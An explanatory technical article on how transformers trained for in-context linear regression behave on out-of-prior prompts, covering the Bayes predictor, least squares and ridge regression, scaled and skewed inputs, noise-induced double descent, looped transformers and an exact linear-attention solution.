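# How transformers trained for in-context regression behave on prompts outside their training prior

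## The experimental setup and what counts as outside the prior

In-context learning is the ability of a sequence model to pick up a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. It became widely known through GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. Given a few French words with their English translations, such a model can translate the next word. This ability is hard to study in language because nobody can list all the tasks in a large body of text or say how often each one occurs. Many researchers therefore study small regression problems, where they choose the distribution of tasks and can often compute the best possible answer.

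In in-context regression, a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) receives several inputs with their outputs, then one more input, and predicts the missing output. It is trained on many random problems drawn from a known distribution, called the prior. On new problems from the same prior, such models can come close to the lowest possible error. It is less clear what they do with a prompt that the prior could not have produced, or almost never would have. The answer matters for an influential account of in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the model learns a prior over tasks during training and updates it using the examples in the prompt.

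### Prompts and the training objective

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, introduced the setup that later studies have mostly kept. A prompt is a sequence

(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x),

where each yᵢ = f(xᵢ) is the output of an unknown function f, the task, and x is the query. For each training prompt the experimenter draws f from a distribution over functions and draws the inputs, independently of f, from a distribution over inputs. In the standard linear case f(x) = wᵀx. The weight vector w and every input have 20 coordinates, each an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outputs carry no noise.

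The network makes a prediction at every input in the sequence, using only the pairs before it. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions, averaged over positions and over random prompts, so one network learns to predict from any number of examples between 0 and 40. Garg and colleagues used a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. They trained it from scratch, without any text, for 500,000 steps of 64 fresh prompts each, or 32 million weight vectors in total. To speed up learning, they began with short prompts whose inputs varied in only 5 coordinates, and reached the full problem after 30,000 steps.

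The square of wᵀx averages 20, so dividing squared errors by 20 gives a normalised error on which the zero predictor, which always outputs 0, scores 1. The trained model scored 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Garg and colleagues also calculated that a model that stored the 32 million weight vectors from its training tasks and used the best match would still have an error of about 0.22. The trained model must therefore compute its answer from the examples in some more general way, at least on prompts like those in training.

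### The Bayes predictor

The best possible answer follows from a short calculation. Fix a prompt P and suppose the model answers a. Averaged over every task and every noise value that could have produced P, each weighted by its posterior probability, the squared error is

E[(a − y)² | P] = (a − E[y | P])² + Var(y | P).

The second term does not depend on a, so the best answer is a = E[y | P], the posterior mean. The training loss is an average of such terms over prompts, and a network that outputs the posterior mean on every prompt attains its minimum. This is the Bayes predictor. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, and Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, both derive it in this way. For linear tasks it takes the form ŵᵀx, with

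ŵ = ∫ w p(w) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) dw ÷ ∫ p(w) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) dw.

Each candidate w has a weight proportional to its prior density times the likelihood of the observed outputs under w. The denominator makes these weights add up to one.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split any model's expected error into the Bayes gap, which is the mean squared distance between the model's predictions and those of the Bayes predictor, and the posterior variance, which no model can reduce and which shrinks only as the prompt gets longer. For networks that output a probability distribution and train on log loss, a parallel argument gives the full posterior predictive distribution instead of its mean. The result holds for any architecture, so it does not show whether a particular network can represent or learn the optimal function, as *The Bayesian Geometry of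 Transformer Attention* (2025) notes.

Agreement with the Bayes predictor is also weaker evidence about a model's prior than it looks. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example with a single observation, x = (1, 1) and y = 1. A Gaussian prior and a "spike-and-slab" prior, which concentrates part of its mass near zero, lead to posteriors with quite different shapes but the same mean, (0.5, 0.5). Both give the same point prediction at the query (1, −1), so comparing only point predictions on that prompt cannot show which prior the model has absorbed.

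### Prompts of probability zero

The Bayes gap is an average over training prompts, so changing the model's answers on a set of prompts with probability zero under the prior leaves it unchanged. With continuous inputs, every individual prompt has probability zero. But if the network and the Bayes predictor are both continuous functions of the prompt, a Bayes gap of zero implies that they agree on the whole support of the prior, meaning every prompt whose neighbourhoods all have positive probability. It does not constrain the network's answers outside the support. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), which introduced prior-data fitted networks (transformers trained on synthetic datasets to output Bayesian predictions), has the same restriction in its proof. It shows that the optimum equals the posterior wherever the prior gives the prompt positive density, which is also where the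 conditional distribution exists.

Two networks can both be perfectly Bayesian on their training distribution and disagree completely elsewhere. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) illustrate this with a toy experiment in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*. They trained 100 small networks, identical except for the random seed, to classify the input 0 as 0 and the input 1 as 1. All of them learned the two points, but their predictions between 0 and 1, where there was no training data, differed from seed to seed. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made these predictions much more similar. The networks were plain feed-forward ones that took a single number as input, so the experiment does not measure how large the effect is for transformers.

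Calling the model Bayesian yields a prediction for an unsupported prompt only with a further assumption about how the model extends its behaviour. In regression, the natural assumption is that it keeps following the formula for ŵ. That formula includes the prior over weights and the noise distribution but not the distribution of inputs, so it can be evaluated at inputs of any size or direction. But training rewarded agreement with the formula only on the inputs that occurred, so whether a network follows it on other inputs is an empirical question.

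Theorists make their assumptions explicit. Wakayama and Suzuki show that when the input distribution shifts, the Bayes gap changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new prompt distributions, which measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one into the other. The bound requires bounded inputs, a Bayes predictor that varies smoothly with the prompt, and a limit on how steeply the network's output can change. If the network is steep, the constant is large and the bound permits large errors. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, study language-style prompts in which the instruction never accompanied the intended task during training. They prove that enough examples can still identify the task, but only for a reference predictor. The training distribution does not determine this predictor's values on such prompts,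 so they fix those values by postulate. Their bound for the actual model has an extra term for the model's distance from the reference predictor.

An architecture's built-in symmetries can also determine how a model behaves outside its training prior. If shifting all inputs by the same amount never changes the model's answer, its behaviour on shifted prompts follows from its behaviour on the originals. Müller and colleagues therefore treat the prior's support as precise only up to the network's invariances.

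### Impossible, improbable and contradictory prompts

Writers often use "out of distribution" for several situations, and the Bayes predictor has different implications in each. A task or an input may be outside the support, or inside it but extremely improbable. The prompt may also contradict every task the prior allows, in which case all likelihoods are zero, the formula for ŵ becomes zero divided by zero, and there is no posterior. These cases can overlap, as the following examples show.

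| Training prior | Test prompt | Position relative to the support | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian weights, no noise | a typical w, tripled in length | inside, with a probability of about 10⁻²⁷ for a vector that long | defined |
| Gaussian weights, no noise | noisy outputs, more than 20 examples | outside: no linear function fits | undefined |
| finite list of weight vectors, Gaussian noise | a w that is not on the list | task outside, prompt inside | defined |
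| finite list of weight vectors, no noise | a w that is not on the list | task and prompt outside | undefined |
| Gaussian weights, inputs from a subspace | inputs that leave the subspace | task inside, inputs outside | defined by the formula, without any training there |

A Gaussian prior allows weights of any size, but in 20 dimensions the squared length of w averages 20 and stays fairly close to it. Tripling a typical w gives a squared length of 180. The chance of a draw at least that long is around one in 10²⁷, so 32 million training tasks will not include one. The exact Bayes predictor is unaffected, because the posterior still exists and the formula still applies. For the trained network, however, such a prompt is effectively impossible, because any error on it adds almost nothing to the expected loss and no training example corrects it. Müller and colleagues see no apparent difference,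 for a trained network, between a likelihood of zero and one very close to zero. Tong and colleagues call very rare pairings of instruction and task "effectively unsupported" for the learned model.

Noise decides whether an unlisted task leads to a contradiction. Raventós and colleagues trained on a finite list of weight vectors w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴹ⁾ with Gaussian noise of variance σ² on the outputs. Gaussian noise can turn any output into any other, so no likelihood is ever exactly zero, and ŵ is a weighted average of the list in which the i-th entry has a weight proportional to

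exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀxⱼ)² / 2σ²).

As σ² shrinks, nearly all the weight moves to the listed task with the smallest squared error on the examples. At exactly zero noise, the posterior is undefined for an unlisted task, but the limit still gives the answer of the nearest listed task. Adding examples at a fixed noise level concentrates the weight in the same way, which can make the exact posterior's predictions worse.

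Whether noisy outputs put a prompt outside the support of the noiseless prior depends on the number of examples. With up to 20 linearly independent inputs, every set of outputs has a weight vector that fits it exactly, so the prompt stays within the support. From the 21st example on, noise almost always takes the prompt outside it.

### Least squares, ridge regression and their symmetries

Write X for the matrix whose rows are the example inputs and y for the vector of outputs. Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest squared error on the examples, and if several weight vectors fit equally well, the shortest of them. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ times the squared length of the weights, which leads to

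ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

When the weights have a standard normal prior and the outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance σ², the Bayes predictor is ridge regression with λ = σ², as Raventós and colleagues derive from the integral above. More noise therefore means a larger penalty. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as stronger shrinkage toward the prior mean of 0.

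Ridge regression becomes least squares as the noise goes to zero, so least squares is the Bayes predictor in the standard noiseless setup. Panwar and colleagues make this point for prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. Such a prompt reveals only the part of w in the span of the example inputs, and the best guess for the rest is its prior mean, zero. The expected normalised error is 1 − k/20 after k examples and reaches 0 at the twentieth. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared a 16-layer transformer, trained on noiseless problems in 8 dimensions, with several textbook methods. The transformer's predictions agreed closely with least squares and clearly less well with ridge regression or a single step of gradient descent.

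Least squares and the Bayes predictor for the standard prior give the same answer on any noiseless linear prompt, however large the norm of its weight vector, so a model that fails on such a prompt matches neither predictor.

An observer who sees only predictions can still test for these methods, because each has symmetries that an arbitrary function of the prompt would lack:

- Both are linear in the outputs. The matrix that multiplies y depends on the inputs alone, so tripling every output triples the prediction.
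- Both ignore the order of the examples, and both give the same answer when one rotation acts on all the inputs, query included.
- Least squares gives the same answer when all inputs, including the query, grow or shrink by a common factor while the outputs stay put: the fitted weights change by the inverse factor and the two changes cancel. With at least 20 independent examples the same holds for any invertible linear change of the inputs, such as stretching one axis. Ridge regression lacks both properties.

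A one-dimensional case shows how the first and last of these work. With one example at x = 1 and y = 1, a query at 1, and a penalty of λ = 0.25, least squares predicts 1 and ridge regression predicts 0.8. Tripling w raises y to 3 and the predictions to 3 and 2.4, so ridge regression is still 20% too low. If instead the example input and the query both shrink to a third while y stays at 1, least squares still predicts 1, but ridge regression drops to about 0.31. If both inputs triple, it rises to about 0.97. Rescaling the inputs by a factor c has the same effect on ridge regression as dividing its penalty by c².

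Scaling the weights therefore cannot distinguish least squares from ridge regression. On noise-free prompts, it multiplies both predictions and the true answer by the same factor, so the relative difference between the predictions stays the same. Separating the two methods requires changing the input scale or the noise. Scaling the weights can, however, detect responses that are not linear in the outputs, such as those of a network whose predictions level off at the largest values in its training data, or of a Bayes predictor for a prior with bounded weights.

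### What a model might do outside the prior

If training has produced a general learning algorithm, the model's error on unfamiliar prompts should stay near that of least squares on the same prompts. The symmetries should also hold, so tripling the weights should triple the predictions, and rescaling all inputs should not reduce relative accuracy. Alternatively, the model might collapse toward its prior. It would then answer as if the task were the nearest allowed one, or shrink its predictions toward zero if the prior has mean zero, and it would respond too little to evidence that the task is unusual. Finally, the model might fail erratically because training does not determine its output on these prompts. Its errors would then exceed those of always predicting zero and would vary between networks that differ only in random seed.

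The zero predictor is the baseline because it ignores the examples, so a model with a higher error has been misled by its prompt. The baseline error changes with the test. If errors are scaled so that the zero predictor scores 1 on training prompts, it scores 9 when the weights triple and 1/9 when all inputs shrink to a third. A normalised error of 0.5 would therefore be well below the baseline in the first case and above it in the second. Garg and colleagues ran tests of both kinds.

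Neither a large error nor an output of zero is conclusive evidence of failure without a comparison with least squares. With noisy outputs and close to 20 examples in 20 dimensions, least squares itself produces very large errors, so a model that reproduces them is following the algorithm. An output of zero can also be correct. When the query is orthogonal to every example input, the examples contain no information about it, and least squares also outputs 0.

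A general algorithm is easiest to distinguish from collapse where the Bayes predictor and ridge regression disagree, as they do for the finite task lists of Raventós and colleagues. They used 8-dimensional tasks with noise variance 0.25 and tested on weight vectors from the full Gaussian distribution. With lists of up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the weighted average over its list and did poorly on new tasks. With longer lists, its predictions moved toward ridge regression, and it clearly outperformed the Bayes predictor for its own training prior on new tasks, though its training loss was above the minimum. More training prompts per task moved the model toward the weighted average when the list was shorter than a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and toward ridge regression when it was longer.

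## A GPT-2-style model tested on altered linear-regression prompts

In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested their trained linear-regression model by changing only the prompts, and later studies often start from these tests. Each test averaged results over 1,280 prompts. The inputs kept their usual mean squared length of 20, except in the scaling tests.

Least squares and the Bayes formula give the same predictions on noiseless linear prompts, so the model's prior over tasks does not explain its departures from least squares in the tests without noise.

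### Inputs in unfamiliar directions

In training, the inputs vary equally in every direction. For the skewed-covariance test, Garg and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian with randomly oriented axes and a variance proportional to 1/i² along the i-th axis. The variances add up to 20, so they run from about 12.5 down to 0.03. The ten widest directions hold 97% of the total, so a good method can predict well after ten or so examples. Up to that point, the model matched least squares, and its error dropped sharply. Its error then levelled off, while that of least squares kept falling to zero. In most cases the model still had less than half the error of a nearest-neighbour rule, which averages the outputs of the three closest examples.

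To improve further, the model would have had to recover w along directions where the inputs hardly vary. Gradient descent is slow in those directions because the error along each one shrinks at a rate proportional to the input variance along it, and a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps. The plateau is consistent with the model performing gradient descent, though the test does not establish that it does.

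Inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace barely hurt the model's predictions. Any eleven inputs from such a subspace are linearly dependent, whereas up to 20 ordinary inputs almost never are, so the model must in effect detect that an eleventh input adds no new direction. Garg and colleagues conclude that it has learned a valid way of orthogonalising the inputs. Earlier exposure to low-dimensional inputs probably doesn't explain the result. The warm-up phase of training added one coordinate every 2,000 steps and so included a period of 10-dimensional prompts, but those subspaces followed the coordinate axes. Models trained without this warm-up also behaved much the same in most tests, and did slightly better on skewed inputs.

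In the orthant test, all example inputs share one random pattern of signs, while the query is drawn as usual and almost always has a different pattern. A nearest-neighbour rule does badly because no example is close to the query. Garg and colleagues describe the model as unaffected. Its errors are small, but they are three times its error on ordinary prompts at 20 examples and about seven times at 40.

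| Change to the prompt | Error, 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace | 0.036 | 0.0014 | 0.00057 |
| examples in one orthant, query anywhere | – | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| query identical to one of the examples | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The shared signs also change the average of xxᵀ over draws. Its eigenvalue is about 13 along the sign pattern and 0.36 in every other direction, while for ordinary inputs every eigenvalue is 1. The largest eigenvalue is about the same as in the skewed-covariance test, yet here the error keeps falling. This suggests that the plateau on skewed inputs comes from the directions with very small variance rather than the single direction with large variance.

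Other tests changed only the query. When it was orthogonal to all the example inputs, the model predicted values near 0, the best possible answer, and its error was close to 1. Stretching the query up to twofold or shrinking it up to sixteenfold hardly raised the error, and accuracy declined slowly beyond that range. Shrinking is the easier case because the true output shrinks too. Garg and colleagues also computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query. It pointed almost exactly along w once there were 20 examples, and along the projection of w onto the span of the example inputs when there were fewer. With the examples held fixed, the network computes something close to the right linear function of the query, at least for queries of roughly normal length.

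### Scaled weights and scaled inputs

Garg and colleagues multiplied either the weight vector or all the inputs, including the query, by 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3. The evaluation code, which Tsipras and Garg (2022) released as *in context learning*, divides every squared error by 20 and doesn't correct for the factor, so the zero predictor's error is the square of the factor. The table gives the errors at 40 examples, first as published and then as a percentage of the zero predictor's error.

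| Factor | Zero predictor | Scaled weights | As % of zero predictor | Scaled inputs | As % of zero predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.0012 | 1.1% | 0.30 | 270% |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.0008 | 0.3% | 0.013 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.06% | 0.0006 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0016 | 0.04% | 0.043 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.0278 | 0.3% | 0.58 | 6% |

When the weight vector is tripled, which never happened in training, the model's error is only 0.3% of the zero predictor's. If the model pulled its predictions back to their usual size, its error would be 44% of the zero predictor's. However, the model does not match least squares exactly. If its predictions were strictly proportional to the example outputs, shrinking the weights to a third would cut the error to about 0.00007, but the error doubled to 0.0012. When the weights are tripled, the error is about five times what strict proportionality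 would give.

In a more severe test of unfamiliar weights, Garg and colleagues retrained the model on weight vectors from a fixed list of 10,000, without noise, and tested it on new Gaussian vectors. These tasks and their prompts are outside the support of the new prior, and using the best vector on the list would leave an error of about 0.5. The retrained model was still nearly as accurate as the original, which had trained on 32 million vectors. Even a model trained on a list of 1,000 learned something from the prompt. Another model, trained on functions computed by small neural networks, could also learn linear functions from examples in the prompt.

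The model coped with larger and smaller outputs in the weight test, so the damage from scaling the inputs must come from the inputs themselves. The model fails when inputs are scaled by 1/3, where its error is 2.7 times that of a zero predictor, which always answers 0. The published error is highest at a factor of 3, at 0.58, but that is 6% of the zero predictor's error at that scale.

Shrinkage toward the prior mean cannot explain this error. On noise-free prompts the ridge estimate misses w by λ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹w, a vector that is never longer than w, so for an average query ridge regression does no worse than the zero predictor, whatever its penalty. The model's predictions must be too large or have the wrong sign. Predictions uniformly 2.6 times too large would produce an error of this size, but so would less regular mistakes, and the average errors are not enough to tell these apart. When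 Garg and colleagues trained three models per setting with different random seeds, the errors on scaled inputs varied widely between them, even in 10 dimensions. This variation, together with an error above the zero predictor's, suggests that the models fail erratically.

### Added noise and the error peak

Garg and colleagues also added noise of variance 1 to every output. The outputs have a variance of 20, so this is a mild disturbance, and yet for least squares it can be ruinous. Write the examples as y = Xw + ε. With more examples than dimensions, the least-squares estimate is

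ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = w + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

For a standard normal query, the expected squared error equals the expected squared length of ŵ − w. With noise of variance 1 this is the expected trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹, which for Gaussian inputs comes to

d / (k − d − 1) for k > d + 1.

With fewer examples than dimensions, the shortest vector that fits the outputs exactly is ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = Pw + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, where P projects onto the span of the example inputs. The part of w outside the span is missing from this estimate, which costs d − k on average, and the noise contributes the expected trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The total is

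(d − k) + k / (d − k − 1) for k < d − 1.

In 20 dimensions, the expected error at 19, 20 and 21 examples is infinite. With about as many examples as dimensions, there is nearly always some direction in which the example inputs hardly vary. Fitting the noisy outputs exactly then requires a huge weight along that direction. A new query varies as much in that direction as in any other, so the huge weight produces a huge error. An average measured over 1,280 prompts is finite, but a few prompts dominate it, so the exact height of a measured peak is unreliable.

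Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 is the Bayes predictor when the prior includes the noise. Its expected error is the expected trace of (XᵀX + I)⁻¹. Adding the identity matrix keeps every eigenvalue at least 1, so the error stays bounded, and an additional example can only reduce the expected error. The table compares the two methods, with errors divided by 20 and approximate values for ridge regression.

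| Examples | Least squares | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 20 | infinite | 0.21 |
| 22 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The least-squares error falls, climbs to a peak and falls again, a pattern called double descent. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (d'Ascoli and Sagun, 2020) points out that the peak in linear regression comes solely from fitting the noise in the outputs. Large neural networks can show a similar peak, even without noise, when the number of training examples matches the number of parameters.

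The transformer's error was close to that of least squares except near 20 examples, where both showed the same kind of peak. The released code also adds noise to the query's true output, which raises every method's score by roughly 0.05. It rescales all outputs by about 2% as well, but neither detail could create or hide a peak.

The peak is good evidence that the network computes minimum-norm least squares, the optimal method for noiseless training. That method characteristically produces an error peak when the prompt has as many examples as dimensions. There would be no peak if the network had inferred from the prompt that the outputs were noisy and switched to the appropriate ridge penalty, or if it had shrunk its answers toward zero. If the network were failing erratically, nothing would make the failure occur at the number of dimensions.

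This supports the Bayesian account more strongly up to the peak than after it. Up to the 20th example, noisy prompts are still possible under the noiseless prior, and the exact Bayes predictor for that prior shows the same rise in error. From the 21st example on, the prompts are no longer possible under that prior, so the posterior is undefined. The model still followed least squares, as a regression procedure would. The Bayesian account predicts this only if we also assume that the network keeps using the Bayes predictor's formula.

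The position of the peak does not show that the network solves least squares exactly. According to *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023), optimally tuned ridge regression has no peak, but when there is a peak, changing the strength of the penalty does not move it. A network that solves least squares approximately, with slight shrinkage as a side effect, would show a lower peak in the same place.

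*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) found that adversarial changes to the prompt moved the predictions of transformers trained without noise most when the number of examples was near the number of dimensions. Transformers trained on noisy outputs were much more stable, which the paper attributes to the optimum for noisy training data being a weighted form of ridge regression. The peak in sensitivity therefore seems to come from the noise-free prior rather than the transformer architecture.

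### Model size and looped networks

Garg and colleagues repeated their tests with models of 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters, on problems in 10 to 50 dimensions. Larger models did much better on skewed covariance and on the orthant test, even where their advantage on ordinary prompts was small. With noisy outputs, error stopped falling at about 1.2 million parameters, by which point it was close to that of least squares. Even the smallest model gave the optimal answer to orthogonal queries. Scaled inputs were the only case with no clear trend across model sizes, so a lack of capacity alone probably doesn't explain the failure at a scale of 1/3.

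These models differ in both depth and width. A looped transformer passes its data through the same layer many times, so the number of computing steps can change without changing the number of parameters. In *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a single layer, applied 20 times in a row, on the same regression task, adding the prompt back in before each pass. With 0.79 million parameters, it matched the standard 12-layer model on ordinary prompts.

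The looped model did better than standard transformers on some altered prompts and worse on others. With skewed covariance, it matched or outperformed standard transformers with up to 20 layers. It also had a lower error peak on noisy outputs, similar to the effect of adding a small ridge penalty. But it did worse than the 12-layer model when the inputs were three times their usual size, and on doubled inputs it was about as accurate as a standard transformer with only 4 layers.

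A lower peak means the model predicts more accurately but matches least squares less closely. Yang and colleagues also found a reduced peak in a standard 4-layer transformer. Linear attention offers a plausible mechanism. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that, on inputs that vary equally in all directions, a trained network of L linear-attention layers behaves like L steps of gradient descent. Stopping after few steps leaves the weights partly unfitted in the directions in which the prompt's inputs vary least, which is where noise adds the most error. The optimal step size is smaller when the training outputs are noisy for the same reason. An incomplete solver should therefore do better than least squares on noisy prompts near 20 examples and worse on skewed noise-free ones. The looped model did better on both, so incomplete solving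 alone cannot explain its results.

Yang and colleagues conclude that their looped network imitates an algorithm on the input distribution it was trained on, and has not found one that works on all inputs. The network does settle on a stable answer and keep it when run for more passes than in training, as an iterative algorithm should. But its error never falls below a certain level, and it is less accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

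The theory is more favourable to looping, under some conditions. In *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) study networks with linear or ReLU attention instead of softmax. They prove that an unlooped network can have zero training loss and still make large errors on a test distribution that differs from the training distribution by an amount exponentially small in the depth. Looped networks that minimise the training loss generalise to most distributions with the same support, provided that the training prompts include some with large covariance eigenvalues.

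Yang and colleagues' experiments hardly meet that condition. At 40 examples, the eigenvalues of XᵀX for ordinary prompts lie roughly between 3 and 117. Tripling the inputs multiplies them by nine, and skewed covariance pushes the largest to about 500. Gaussian inputs could in principle produce all these values, but they will not have occurred in training. Gatmiry and colleagues also show that looping cannot solve the problem of scale. For any such network with L layers, multiplying the example inputs and outputs by some factor between 1 and 2ᴸ puts the prediction off by at least a quarter. With 12 layers, that factor could be as large as 4,096, so this result does not explain failures at a factor of 3 in a softmax network.

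More passes during training may reduce error outside the training distribution. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), a linear transformer reached zero loss on its training distribution with few passes, but adding more still lowered its error on other distributions. The extra passes moved the learned solution toward generic gradient descent, which depends less on the particular training inputs.

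### Support and criticism from later work

Later results support the contrast between changed tasks and changed inputs. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that linear attention tolerates new tasks and new query distributions but fails when the inputs have a new covariance. Larger nonlinear transformers were more robust in its experiments. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) suggests that successful adaptation depends on the type of shift and the diversity of the training tasks.

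Robustness to scaled weights does not hold for every training prior. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) reports that transformers trained on a mixture of linear regressions were fairly sensitive to scaling of the weights, though they handled small additive changes. The posterior mean for the mixture prior behaved similarly on both tests, so the transformers reproduced the Bayes predictor's sensitivity. With scaled inputs, the transformers were more sensitive than the posterior mean. Under both priors, then, the networks stay close to their Bayes predictor when the weights are scaled, but not when the inputs are.

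Whether such models perform linear regression at all is still disputed. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) argues that they do not, partly because accuracy dropped sharply once outputs passed a boundary value.

In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the original pretrained models prompts longer than those used in training. The training prompts had at most 41 input-output pairs, although the architecture has room for 101. Beyond 41 pairs the error rose, while least squares on noise-free examples would have stayed exact. Saglam and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to position encodings that training never adjusted. Adding a weighted sum of average attention-head outputs to each layer largely restored accuracy, with only 96 learned weights in total. Fine-tuning about 196,000 parameters with a standard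 low-rank method did not notably improve accuracy.

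## Linear attention under changed input covariance

No one has derived the algorithm that the GPT-2-style model implements, so its failures on rescaled inputs are hard to explain. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* derives the exact trained solution for a much smaller network with a single layer of linear attention. The formula gives the network's output for any prompt, including prompts that are impossible under the training prior, and shows what the weights encode about the training distribution.

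### The model and its trained solution

The network receives the prompt as a matrix E with one column per example. Each column holds an input with its output underneath, and a last column holds the query with a 0 in place of the missing output. An ordinary attention layer scores pairs of columns, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one (the softmax step), and uses them to average the columns' contents. Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the raw scores. For M examples the layer computes

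E + P E (EᵀQE) / M,

where P and Q are the trained matrices. The bottom-right entry of the result, where the 0 stood, is the prediction.

The training prompts have N examples each, standard normal weight vectors, noise-free outputs, and Gaussian inputs with mean zero and a fixed covariance Λ. The analysis idealises training as gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the average loss over infinitely many prompts. Because the prediction multiplies entries of P by entries of Q, the loss is not convex, and training could in principle stop at a poor solution. The paper proves that it reaches a global minimum if the initial weights are small and have a particular balanced form. At that minimum, P has a single nonzero entry, in its bottom-right corner, and Q is zero outside the block that compares inputs with inputs. Apart from a constant that can move freely between P and Q, that entry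 is 1 and the block is Γ⁻¹, with

Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ / N) I,

where tr Λ is the sum of the input variances.

With these values, Q gives each example the score xᵢᵀΓ⁻¹x, which measures how well its input lines up with the query x. P picks out the outputs, and the layer averages them with the scores as weights:

ŷ = (1/M) Σ yᵢ (xᵢᵀΓ⁻¹x) = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

Least squares, given enough examples, has almost the same form:

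ŷ = xᵀ ((1/M) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ · (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The two methods differ only in the middle matrix, which least squares computes from each prompt's inputs and the network learns in training and then keeps fixed. If the training prompts are long, Γ is close to Λ. If the test prompt is also long and its inputs come from the training distribution, the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ is close to Λ too, so the two methods nearly agree. If the fixed matrix is the identity, the formula becomes the "averaging" estimator that Garg and colleagues used as one of their simple baselines.

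The 1/N terms in Γ make the network's predictions smaller. When all input variances are 1, Γ⁻¹ is the identity times a number g. The network's estimate of the weights is then gSw, where S is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ in the prompt, and its expected normalised error is

g²(1 + (d + 1)/M) − 2g + 1.

For M = N, the best choice is g = 1/(1 + (d + 1)/N). In 20 dimensions with training prompts of 40 examples, g is 0.66 and the error at 40 examples is 0.34. The GPT-2-style model's error there was 0.0006, and the error of least squares is 0. A single linear attention layer is therefore far from the Bayes predictor even on its own training distribution. It minimizes the training loss for its architecture, but that architecture cannot invert a matrix that changes from prompt to prompt.

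### Each shift read off the formula

The weight vector w affects the prediction only through the outputs in the prompt, and the prediction is linear in those outputs. Tripling w therefore triples the prediction exactly, at any prompt length. Once the prompts are long enough, the model predicts accurately for a w of any size or direction. If the outputs are not a linear function of the inputs, the prediction approaches that of the best linear fit.

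Noise in the outputs adds the term xᵀΓ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σ εᵢxᵢ to the prediction. This term has mean zero, and its expected square shrinks like 1/M. For a network trained on 40-example prompts in 20 dimensions, noise of variance 1 adds about 0.02 to a normalised error of 0.57 when the prompt has 20 examples. The error does not peak at 20 examples because the network inverts no matrix at test time. Least squares and the GPT-2-style model both have an error peak there, which is one sign that the GPT-2-style model runs a different algorithm from the linear attention network.

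A shifted query also does little harm, because the examples determine a linear function and the network evaluates it at whatever query it receives. If the training variances are equal, the network predicts exactly 0 for a query orthogonal to every example input, which is close to what Garg and colleagues observed in the full transformer.

Changed inputs are different. If the test inputs have covariance Λ′, the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ approaches Λ′ and the fixed matrix no longer cancels it. With long prompts the prediction tends to

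xᵀ Λ⁻¹ Λ′ w.

Multiplying all inputs by c makes Λ′ equal to c²Λ, so the network outputs c² times the correct value. For example, if the correct output for a prompt is 5, tripling every input, including the query, raises it to 15. In the formula, each yᵢ and each xᵢ triples, so the average of yᵢxᵢ is nine times larger. The query contributes another factor of 3, so the network outputs 135, nine times the correct value.

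An error of eight times the right answer gives a squared error 64 times that of the zero predictor. For the linear network trained on 40 examples and tested on 40, the shrinkage in g reduces this to about 42 times. The GPT-2-style model's error in the same test was 6% of the zero predictor's, more than 600 times smaller than the linear network's. At a scale of 1/3, the linear network does better than the GPT-2-style model. Its predictions shrink to less than a ninth of the right answer, and its error is 86% of the zero predictor's, compared with 270% for the GPT-2-style model.

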